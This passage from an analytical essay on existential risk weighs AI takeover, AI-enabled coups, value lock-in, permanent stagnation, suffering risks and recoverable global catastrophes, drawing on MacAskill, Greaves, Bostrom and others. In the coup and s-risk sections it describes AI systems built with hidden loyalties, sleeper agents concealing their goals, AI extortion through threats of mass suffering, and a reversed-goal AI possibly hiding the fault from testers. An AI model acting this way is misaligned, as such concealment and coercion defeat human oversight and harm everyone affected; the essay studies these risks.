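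0.75 × 1.1 − 0.25 × 50 ≈ −11.7.

Extinction without a successor has an effect of zero on this scale, so the takeover is worse. The difference may be larger when the takeover is compared with a pandemic that killed only humans. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation after such a pandemic, and an expanding AI could prevent that.

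The result depends on whether there are aliens within reach and what they would do. Soares and Bensinger expect the nearest to be more than 100 million light-years away, which would leave a vast region that nobody else could settle for a very long time. They also guess that a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with their own misaligned AI, and displacing a rival paperclip maximiser would not make the universe worse. If the aliens were cruel, keeping them out would be a benefit. If the AI used its resources as in the hopeful future, its effect would be about +24 even after subtracting the aliens' losses.

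## Lost potential without extinction or AI takeover

If AI systems reliably did what people told them, the futures in test cases 1 and 2, in which a misaligned AI kills or rules everyone, would not happen. But people could still give terrible instructions, and obedient AI could make the results much harder to undo. A few people might use it to rule forever, or a whole society might use it to make its current moral opinions permanent. Humanity might also avoid both dangers by giving up advanced technology, and never achieve most of what it could have.

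All three outcomes involve *lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of civilisation as locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Lock-in does not require escape to be impossible. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that in some of the central cases the people in power could change course but never will.

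### How a few people could take power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could end leaders' dependence on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate. According to the paper, this could happen in both democracies and dictatorships once AI surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking and can control robots that replace soldiers.

In one of the report's scenarios, a military facing a rival power buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. A chief executive who had replaced the company's staff with obedient AI could also order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, and no other human would need to know. That generation would pass the loyalty on until secretly loyal systems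 were running military robots. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to develop weapons or hack into the army's robots. The group might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

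None of this requires misaligned AI. But if the plotters' AI were secretly misaligned, they might win power and then lose it to the AI, which would turn case 4 into case 1 or 2.

### Why the regime might not end

Past rulers eventually lost power to mutinies, strikes, foreign armies or death. AI workers would not go on strike, and a ruler could use them to replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

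Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a regime could also survive changes of leadership. As *Persistent Path-Dependence* summarises it, the rulers would train an AGI to understand a constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. They would give the AGI power over the police and the military, and store copies in several places so that no single accident could destroy it. Later AI systems might drift as they learned, so the regime would periodically reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution.

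The ruler might not die either. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If a regime could also design the preferences of future generations, its subjects might sincerely support it, so it would need little surveillance. Foreign armies would not threaten a world government, or a smaller state if defence became much easier than attack.

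The regime would not need all these methods from the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure only ten years in power, but uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether it works depends on how the risk changes from one stage to the next. If the regime has a 10% chance of falling in every stage, its chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is

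0.9^10 ≈ 35%,

and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. Permanent rule therefore requires the risk to keep shrinking, which is a much stronger claim than that AI would help dictators last longer.

### Objections to permanence

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that case and calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

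In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not keep values stable. Cities, firms and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, and it "consistently rots". This is a good objection to relying on long life alone. But reloading a stored original is meant to deal with this kind of drift, and no nation has been able to do that. Reloading might still fail if the original gave foolish answers about situations its designers had never imagined.

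Hanson also expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he thinks "forever" is the wrong word. Even if he is right, a billion years of tyranny would still be a catastrophe. His more serious objection is that he doubts anyone could take over the world. A coup in one country leads to world rule only if that country dominates all the others, and Hanson is sceptical of the sudden leap in AI ability that he thinks this would require. MacAskill replies that AI progress could speed up so much that even a small lead would soon become decisive.

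*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure because police cannot frighten an AI agent into confessing, AI systems may develop in ways the regime cannot control, and automation will make many citizens redundant and angry. The first two reasons are predictions that the AI will not stay obedient, in which case the future is no longer case 4. Angry citizens threaten the regime only if they can act on their anger, and automation would have taken away their power to strike.

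The evidence of permanence that Sienicki and Sienicki ask for is incomplete here. The explanation of why strikes and mutinies would fail is good, but the claim that nothing else would bring the regime down for millions of years is much more speculative, because it depends on technology that nobody has built.

### Is case 4 a catastrophe?

In Case 4, the small group rules permanently, so the remaining question is how good the future would be under its rule. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) notes that a dictator could produce anything from the worst possible society to the best.

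There is an argument for optimism. Suppose a ruler's preferences have the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on personal wants and y is spending on moral goals. If f levels off while g keeps rising steadily, a ruler who owns a galaxy will soon run out of worthwhile things to buy for personal use. Even a weak wish to do good would then direct almost all the resources. But some selfish wants may never level off, such as a desire to collect star systems the way people collect stamps. The ruler's moral goals may also be mistaken, and the money might go on endless temples to a favourite god. MacAskill adds that people who seize power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that dictators need never listen to anyone who disagrees with them.

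Suppose the group has a one-in-five chance of doing as well as a free humanity, and the future would otherwise have almost no value. The expected loss is then about 80% of the future's value, which makes case 4 an existential catastrophe at Greaves's 50% threshold but not at 90%. This seems about right, though rule by a group known to be cruel would meet both thresholds. Permanently taking away everyone else's say would be a grave wrong even if the rulers turned out to be kind.

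### Mistaken values that nobody can correct

Values can become locked in without a dictator. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, in an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), that these wrongs were often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. Any of those societies might well have made its values permanent with a clear conscience if it had been able to. Our society is unlikely to be the first with nothing important left to learn.

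Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing new generations to share their makers' values could end it. People might also edit their own minds. A religious believer could choose a faith that no evidence could shake, and social pressure might push others to make similar edits to prove their loyalty to a cause. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI could let people make commitments they could never revoke, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if doing so hurt them too.

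Some early decisions could be wrong whichever way they went. If the law treated conscious digital beings as property, enormous numbers of them might live much worse lives than they could have. If it gave them full voting rights, they might quickly outnumber humans and control the government. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance would consider that a disaster. The first division of other star systems could also last indefinitely if settlers could easily defend them, so a careless "finders keepers" rule might determine who held most of the universe's resources.

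Preventing this may require some lock-in, such as permanent rules that protect free debate. Hanson warns that any central power strong enough to limit competition while humanity reflects could end up locking in humanity's values. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a partial remedy in international laws that need explicit reauthorisation, though a powerful institution could still renew its own mandate every time.

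### Is permanent stagnation a catastrophe?

In case 5, the world permanently bans advanced AI and stagnates. Bostrom counts this as an existential catastrophe, even if people are safe and reasonably happy, because humanity never reaches technological maturity.

As in case 2, the loss is enormous if value grows in proportion to resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilisation from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

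Many people would not call case 5 a catastrophe, because nobody has to suffer or die early because of the ban, and the people who might have lived around other stars will never exist, so they can't miss anything. Some environmentalists might even prefer this outcome, since they think the universe should remain largely a nature reserve and that settling it would be a disaster.

The ban in case 5 might also not last. The best arguments that a regime could last forever rely on AGI enforcers, immortal rulers and designed populations. A world that had given up advanced technology would have none of these, so any generation might repeal the ban. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, a thousand-year ban would take up only a millionth of that time. A ban on AI also need not stop progress in medicine or energy. A proposal to halt AI development is therefore not necessarily a proposal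 for case 5.

If the stagnation is permanent, a gamble can help people decide how bad they think it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill call one future twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the better future, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as getting the other for certain. Anyone who thinks case 5 for certain is better than a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction must therefore value case 5 at more than half of the best, so for them it is not an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds. Most people would probably rate the certainty higher, and so would not share the view about scale that Bostrom's verdict depends on.

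### Common-sense utopia

The same measure of value gives stranger results for futures that sound very good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, animals hardly suffer, and science still advances without endangering anyone.

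Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a common-sense utopia might contain only a tiny part of the value of a best feasible future, which they define as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half of that value. A common-sense utopia could fall short because it occupies only one solar system, but a much larger civilisation could also lose most of the value in other ways.

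A civilisation could lose most of its potential by creating the wrong population. If the best world is the one with the most total well-being, it might contain vast numbers of modestly happy beings, and a small population living superb lives would miss almost all of the possible value. But if lives add value only when they are good enough to pass some threshold, a universe full of happy but very short-lived digital minds could be worse than an empty one. A civilisation could also misunderstand well-being. It might fill the universe with machines that feel constant bliss when friendship and knowledge matter more, or pursue friendship and knowledge when bliss matters more. It might also ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

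Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of such factors. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six of them. The average is 0.78, but the product is only about 0.02, so one low score removes most of the value of a future that does well on everything else. In another version of the model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The best future in a thousand is then worth about 0.48 and the average future about 0.03, which is roughly 6.5% of the best.

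The model is helpful, but its result depends heavily on its assumptions. Multiplication makes sense for consciousness if a world without it has no well-being at all. It is less convincing for diversity, because a billion very similar people could still lead excellent lives. If the six factors were added instead of multiplied, the same future would keep 78% of the value.

### Does value have a low ceiling?

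A natural reply is that value has an upper limit and common-sense utopia is already close to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* supports this with the intuition that no future could be good enough to justify trading a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This intuition shows only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1% of any better future. Showing that it is worth more than half would require rejecting the trade at 50-50 odds too, which many people would do.

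Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this intuition is surprisingly hard to turn into a consistent theory. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity's contribution covers only a tiny part of the value curve. That part is almost straight, so doubling humanity's contribution would still roughly double its value.

The ceiling could apply only to the difference humanity makes, but then the theory has to combine good things with bad ones. Suppose it limits them separately, good things to 1 and bad things to −1, and one solar system of good things is enough to reach 0.5. A civilisation fills all 10^22 stars within reach, and everything is excellent except for one star system that is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. The good things are worth at most 1 and the bad system subtracts at least 0.5, so the total is at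 most half the maximum, even though only one star system in 10^22 is bad.

The theory also gives an odd result if it subtracts bad from good before applying the limit. A future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happy galaxies, would have no overall value, but adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great.

These are serious problems for anyone who wants a formula. But someone may reasonably be more confident that a common-sense utopia would be a great success than that the formulas rest on the right assumptions. For instance, Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that a moral view can rank any two prospects, which they admit is "very substantive". Their argument makes a low ceiling on value harder to defend but doesn't rule it out.

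### How much loss is "drastic"?

Bostrom's definition requires the loss of potential to be "drastic" but gives no figure. MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century but expects a surviving future to achieve less than 10% of the best feasible value. If "drastic" means losing 90% of what was feasible, a surviving future of average value would count as an existential catastrophe. About 81% of futures would count in the model with five random factors, which does not include extinction.

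Raising the threshold to 99% would exclude many of these futures, but common-sense utopia would still count as a catastrophe if value grows in proportion to resources, because it would fall short by a factor of billions. If value has a low ceiling, common-sense utopia would be far from counting as a catastrophe at either threshold. Whether a future counts therefore depends on what makes a future valuable as well as on the percentage chosen.

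Greaves's definition handles ordinary futures better because it measures loss from prior expectations. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100, taking MacAskill's figures as exactly 80% for the chance of survival and 10% for the value of a surviving future gives an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. A surviving future worth 10 exceeds that, and an outcome would have to be worth less than 4 to count as a catastrophe at the 50% threshold. Under the proportional view, however, common-sense utopia would be worth almost nothing and would still count as a catastrophe.

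Most people would find it absurd to put common-sense utopia in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Moorhouse makes the related point in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one would still contain real joy and freedom, possibly far more than humanity has enjoyed so far. Stating what percentage of value such a future loses, and compared with which alternative, is clearer than calling it a catastrophe. That word is better kept for outcomes that leave the world much worse than people had reason to expect.

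## Outcomes worse than extinction

Some futures would be worse than extinction. In test case 7, an AI-run civilisation spreads through space and fills it with suffering. Extinction is at zero on the scale of value, so this civilisation has negative value if its suffering outweighs its good.

### What counts as an s-risk

An *s-risk*, or suffering risk, is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". They judge significance against the future suffering that people should expect and could affect. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) instead requires the suffering to vastly exceed all that has existed on Earth so far. The two standards can give different results.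 If someone already expects suffering across whole galaxies, suffering in one more star system may not be significant by the first standard, though it could easily meet the second.

Neither definition subtracts happiness from suffering. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future with 10^35 happy ones. They count this as an s-risk even though only about one being in ten billion is unhappy, but they don't count it as an existential risk. So only some s-risks are worse than extinction.

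The loss from an outcome worse than extinction can exceed 100%, because Greaves measures losses against immediate, painless extinction. In the earlier example, the future had an expected value of 74. An event that led to a future worth −50 would cause a loss of 124 points, or 168% of the loss from extinction. The formula sets only a minimum loss, so this event gets the same label as extinction.

Since nothing limits how far below zero a future can fall, a small probability can outweigh everything else. Adding a 1% chance of a future worth −10,000 to the same example gives

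0.99 × 74 + 0.01 × (−10,000) ≈ −27.

Anyone who rejects this result has to dispute the 1% figure or deny that a future could be a hundred times as bad as the best future is good.

### Conflict and threats between AI systems

An AI system seeking more territory could threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless a rival that aims to prevent suffering gives way. The first system could make this threat even if it had no desire for anyone to suffer and would waste resources by carrying it out. Althaus and Gloor point out that this kind of extortion works when one side is compassionate and the other is not.

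DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* argues that AI systems could fail to reach a deal that would leave both sides better off, because the known causes of war between rational humans would also apply to them. For example, each side may misjudge how much the other will concede, or doubt that the other will keep its word.

This route requires at least two powerful parties with conflicting goals. One must be able to create suffering on an enormous scale, and another must care enough about that suffering to be worth threatening. Bargaining must also fail, since nobody needs to carry out a threat that works. Highly capable systems might be much better than governments at finding compromises, but a single failure could be enough. Baumann (2017) suggests giving AI systems *surrogate goals*, extra goals that serve as decoys. If an AI also cared about preventing the destruction of a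 worthless object, an extortionist might threaten to destroy that object instead. The decoy would help only if the extortionist found it as useful a target as the real goal.

### An AI aligned almost correctly

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to cause pain for its own sake. DiGiovanni argues that an AI its developers had almost aligned could be more dangerous in this respect, because suffering would already matter to its decisions. If an error reversed that part of its goals, it would try to increase suffering rather than prevent it.

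OpenAI once made a harmless mistake of this kind. It meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as it could. DiGiovanni takes a subtler example from Bostrom, in which an AI has the goal of creating happy minds but a flawed idea of happiness, and so fills the world with minds that suffer.

A near miss could cause an astronomical disaster only if the AI's goals refer to suffering or happiness and the error reverses those goals or misidentifies what counts as either. Giving those goals too little weight would make the AI indifferent instead. The developers must also fail to notice the error before the AI becomes too powerful to correct. A complete reversal should be fairly easy to spot in testing unless the system hides it. A mistaken idea of happiness is harder to detect because nobody has a reliable test for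 what an artificial mind feels.

### Cruel or fanatical people with powerful AI

MacAskill warns that people who seize power are unusually likely to be sadistic, which fits research DiGiovanni cites linking sadism with a manipulative personality. A ruler could also inflict suffering without being a sadist. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is necessary to deter or reform them, and a fanatic could apply that belief without limit to heretics or defeated enemies.

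To bring about an outcome worse than extinction, a tyrant would need AI that obeyed cruel orders, enough power to stop anyone from interfering, and a very large number of victims. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) treats the ability to create new beings as a basic risk factor, because severe misery would be comparatively limited if the number of lives were fixed. A tyrant who could copy digital prisoners could cause billions of times more suffering than one who tortured everyone on Earth. Permanent rule would increase the total further.

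An AI could also become vengeful even if its owner is not cruel. DiGiovanni suggests that training might favour systems that retaliate, or that a system might learn from human writing to imitate vengeful people.

### Digital minds made for work or simulation

The remaining route doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Most farmers don't want animals to suffer, yet the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Baumann argues that digital workers could suffer a similar fate if they were cheap, useful and hard to empathise with.

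An AI's simulations could also contain suffering. An AI might model people in great detail to predict what they would do in a conflict, and those models might be conscious. Bostrom calls harming simulated minds in this way *mindcrime*. An AI studying what alien civilisations were like might simulate the evolution of life on many planets, including the hunger and disease, since removing the pain could make the results less accurate.

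This requires that computers can suffer, which is still uncertain, and that someone has a use for astronomical numbers of such minds. The suffering must also be useful or hard to remove, and whoever is in charge must care too little to remove it anyway. DiGiovanni says that an s-risk of this kind would be unlikely by default if designers could easily make productive minds that barely suffer. Solving alignment would not rule it out, because humans could be the ones in charge.

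In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about the overall welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one is created, assuming the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040. Of the 52 who answered, 20% expected welfare to be negative. The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral. Optimists thought developers might design minds to be happy, happy minds might work better, and digital minds might be able to modify themselves. Pessimists pointed to painful training, monotonous work and a lack of legal protection.

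### Does the catastrophe have to last?

Greaves tests the importance of permanence with a case called "short-lived astronomical suffering". In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people whose lives are nothing but torture. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

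A sadist who tortures enough victims destroys as much expected value as extinction would. Whether the loss is permanent depends on when the counting starts. Suppose that the torture happens before 2200 and is worth −150, the future after 2200 is worth 100, and nothing else counts. The total from the 2020s onward is −50, and nothing that happens later can change what the sadist did. The total from 2200 onward is 100, because it excludes the torture.

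Greaves uses the second way of counting to exclude this case, because the case is unrealistic and the catastrophes people worry about reduce value across the whole future. That is reasonable for a term meant to focus attention on those catastrophes, but the sadist's victims still matter just as much. Extinction destroys most of the future's value only if it is permanent, because that value comes from good things that would have happened over a very long time. Torture is bad while it happens, so enough of it in a single century could be worse than extinction. Neither Althaus and Gloor's definition of s-risk nor Baumann's requires permanence, and both would include this case.

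### How much weight should suffering have?

Whether a mixed future is better than extinction depends on how suffering compares with happiness. Let H be the amount of happiness in the future, S the amount of suffering, and N the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. The value of the future is

V = H − N × S,

which is above zero only if H/S is greater than N.

Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight, so for them N, the number of units of happiness needed to balance one unit of suffering, is 1. A future with 100 units of happiness and one of suffering is then worth 99. If N is 1,000, the same future is worth −900. Two people can therefore agree on everything that will happen and disagree about whether extinction would be a loss. In Althaus and Gloor's example of 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones, N would have to exceed ten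 billion for extinction to be better, if each being counts as one unit.

*Suffering-focused ethics* is a family of views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Some of these views hold that it takes a large amount of happiness to outweigh a small amount of suffering, and others that no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. A related view, the *Asymmetry*, holds that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

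The strictest views imply that a painless end to all life would be better than almost any realistic future, which most people find very hard to accept. Weighting suffering and happiness equally is also uncomfortable, since it would justify a galaxy of torture in exchange for slightly more than a galaxy of bliss. A moderate N makes the second problem much less severe and avoids the first if the future is reasonably happy, but any particular value of N looks arbitrary.

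Knutsson makes an argument that does not depend on choosing N. We may drive a little dangerously to get an injured person to hospital, but not merely to give a passenger more pleasure. Creating a vast future mainly for its happiness resembles the second case, because it exposes some beings to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for the benefit of others. The argument is much weaker when the alternative is the violent death of everyone alive, since saving people's lives does more than add pleasure. Knutsson accepts that these deaths would be disasters for those who died, but doubts that the absence of later happy generations would be bad.

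### Are these outcomes too unlikely to matter?

DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Few agents want to create suffering, and there is no direct evidence of suffering on a cosmic scale. Basing decisions on a tiny probability of enormous harm can also seem misguided, as in Pascal's wager, where the prospect of an infinite reward outweighs any doubt that God exists.

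Baumann replies that the probability is not tiny, because s-risks could arise in many unrelated ways. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

This shows how small risks can add up, but the routes are not independent. Several require machines that can suffer, so if such machines are impossible, none of those routes is possible. The 1% figure also needs its own evidence. Factory farming is good evidence that indifference can produce suffering on a huge scale, but it has little bearing on AI extortion or reversed goals.

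Published estimates do not establish how likely s-risks are. In *are there cause priortizations estimates for s risks*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one commenter knows of no public estimates and reports that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk consider conflict between AGI systems the most worrying s-risk. Caviola and Saad's 20% is the share of experts who expected digital minds' welfare to be negative overall. It is not the probability of an s-risk, because negative welfare overall could mean mild unhappiness in a fairly small population. Their sample also probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds important.

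General surveys of AI risk can miss digital suffering. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of 24 risks over five years. Their scale covered ten areas of harm, none of which directly covered harm to AI systems. They told experts to adapt the human rights column when rating risks to AI welfare, but many found this difficult, and the team left those ratings out of its main figure.

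The objection therefore refutes any claim to know that s-risks are likely, but it doesn't justify treating their probability as zero. How much a poorly understood 0.1% or 1% chance should influence decisions depends on how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone can do something about it.

### Case 7 and the trouble with a single label

Case 7 is an s-risk that has come true. It is also an existential catastrophe on every definition based on lost value or potential, if the suffering outweighs any happiness and people had reason to hope for something better. People who disagree about whether extinction would be a loss can agree that this future is worse than an empty universe. But Greaves's extinction definition does not cover it, because intelligent, sentient life from Earth continues.

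*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls s-risks "a special class of existential risks". That description fits case 7 but not every s-risk. In Baumann's example, a successful civilisation runs on suffering computer processes, which could be an s-risk without being an existential risk. An empty universe is an existential risk without being an s-risk. Baumann adds that if humanity's "potential" means a future free of severe suffering, every s-risk is an existential risk by definition.

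Using one label for both extinction and worse outcomes is most misleading when an action makes one less likely and the other more likely. Partial progress on alignment might do this by turning some AI systems that would have been indifferent to people into near misses, whose goals are close to the intended ones but still wrong. The probabilities and values below are invented.

| Outcome | Value | Probability before | Probability after |
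|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | 69.9% | 79% |
| Extinction | 0 | 30% | 20% |
| Astronomical suffering | −5,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Expected value** | | **64.9** | **29** |

Expected value falls by more than half, even though the total probability of existential catastrophe falls from 30.1% to 21%. With these probabilities, the step does more harm than good if the suffering future is more than about ten times as bad as the good future is good.

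Alignment work could raise or lower the risk of suffering. DiGiovanni notes that it could prevent an indifferent AI from running vast numbers of suffering minds, but could also give a cruel ruler a more obedient tool. Other efforts to prevent extinction have a similar problem. Althaus and Gloor suggest that disaster shelters might help humanity survive, but that humanity might have worse values after rebuilding.

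Knutsson concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only by means that do not increase the risk of large-scale suffering. Taken literally, this rule could count against deflecting an asteroid, because humans can cause future suffering only if they survive. A less strict rule is to estimate the two risks separately and state how much of one is worth accepting to reduce the other. Some measures, such as preventing wars between major powers, may not require that choice because they could make both extinction and astronomical suffering less likely.

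## Catastrophes from which humanity could recover

In test case 6, an AI-assisted attack kills a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, and the survivors rebuild. This is a *global catastrophe*, meaning very large worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. Some researchers use the term more broadly and count extinction as the most extreme kind, so a published estimate of "global catastrophic risk" may or may not include extinction.

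### Where researchers draw the line

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) considered an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage too small to be a global catastrophe. A pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count, even if it spared some regions entirely. They left the definition vague for disasters between these bounds.

The most common threshold is now much higher. In *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places could best withstand such events, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) put it at the death of at least 10% of the world's population within months to years. A few researchers have set the threshold at the death of a quarter of humanity, and others ignore the death toll and ask whether global civilisation collapses.

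These thresholds are arbitrary. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, so it easily passes the 2008 test but fails the 10% test. The money test is even odder, because a long recession could cost $10 trillion and kill very few people. Small differences in wording matter too. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus is whether the human population will *fall* by at least 10% within five years. The population currently grows by about 70 million a year, so if the 800 million deaths in case 6 were spread evenly over five years, the population would fall by only about 6%. A fixed number doesn't show whether humanity would recover, but it is still useful to forecasters, who have to agree on what they are predicting, and to legislators, who usually set theirs far lower.

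Case 6 is a global catastrophe by the 2008 bounds and by the 10% threshold, but not by a definition that requires a quarter of humanity to die. It isn't an existential catastrophe, because the survivors rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery doesn't have to restore today's institutions or technologies, but people must keep or regain meaningful influence over their future. If the survivors rebuilt their cities under a permanent dictatorship, the outcome would be case 4 instead.

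Nobody would know on the day of the attack that the survivors would recover. On Greaves's expected-value definition, the attack could therefore count as an existential catastrophe at the time, but only if it made permanent ruin very likely. If failing to recover is as bad as extinction, the attack would have to raise the chance of failure by roughly 50 percentage points to meet the lower threshold. The evidence on recovery suggests that losing a tenth of humanity would raise it by far less.

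### Would enough people survive?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters much worse than case 6. Rodriguez expects that tens of millions of people would survive indefinitely even if half of humanity died and the world's food, water and power systems failed. Leftover supplies would give some of them between one and ten years to learn to farm, fish or hunt. Even a disaster that wrecked infrastructure, temporarily cooled the climate and left only 800,000 people alive would probably not lead to extinction within a generation. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

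These are one researcher's judgements, but the reasoning behind them is easy to check. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is

0.99^800 ≈ 0.03%,

or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, and each group still has a 99% chance of dying out, the figure rises to 45%. Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups so large would be that fragile.

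The calculation assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the others. That is fairly reasonable for droughts and local epidemics, but not for a hostile AI, which could search for survivors everywhere. If there were a 1% chance that it would find and kill all of them, the risk of extinction would be at least 1%, about 30 times the earlier figure. Research on natural disasters and wars is therefore good evidence about case 6, where the attack ends, but poor evidence about case 1, where the attacker remains.

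An AI could also stop survivors from rebuilding without killing them. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Those societies had to try to recover while colonisers were taking their land, which is much harder than recovering from disease alone.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

Recovery requires more than survival, and Rodriguez's estimates don't cover permanent stagnation or dystopia. In *How long until recovery after collapse*, Florian Jehn estimated how long humanity would take to return from foraging to industry.

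| Step | Typical time | How likely is it to happen again? |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to farming | 2,000 years, or perhaps 500 after a partial setback | Doubtful, since modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years and farmed for only a small part of that time |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | 2,500 years | Fairly likely, since China, Europe and the Americas all did it independently |
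| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | Uncertain, since it arguably began only once, in Britain, and people have already used up much of the easily reached coal and metal |

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. That is a very long time for the people living through it, but short compared with the hundreds of millions of years for which Earth may remain habitable. The doubts in the last column matter more than the length of the delay, because a civilisation that never industrialised again would be an example of what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation.

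Few disasters would send everyone back to foraging. The survivors of case 6 would still number more than seven billion, and they would have libraries, machines and working farms. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* that people could dig metal out of landfills even after a much deeper collapse. They also list obstacles that would be harder to overcome, such as a climate less stable than that of the last 10,000 years and the permanent loss of technical knowledge.

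Lost knowledge can kill people quickly. Rodriguez gives the example of the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But between one and two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers, who know how to feed themselves without industry.

Archaeology offers some direct evidence of how populations recover. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used radiocarbon dates to trace the rise and fall of populations over the last 30,000 years. Most declines lasted between 100 and 500 years, and populations that had suffered more of them recovered faster. Modern civilisation has had little experience of such declines, so it may recover somewhat more slowly.

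People can improve their chances of recovering from a catastrophe in advance. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) treats the speed and extent of recovery as something a society can engineer, for instance by storing "recovery kits" of essential knowledge. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway already holds more than a million seed samples. Jehn and Rössler's team found that good government, self-sufficiency in food, geographic isolation and decentralisation all help, but that no place is resilient to every threat. Australia did best across the widest range of disasters, but it would still need to keep trading.

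### How a recoverable disaster could become permanent

A society that could recover from one disaster may not survive a second. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world so damaged by nuclear war that it cannot divert an asteroid. Denkenberger and colleagues add that the trauma of a collapse might lead to global totalitarianism, or leave people with worse values that advanced AI later locks in. They note, however, that a collapse of industry would also delay advanced AI, perhaps long enough for those values to fade first.

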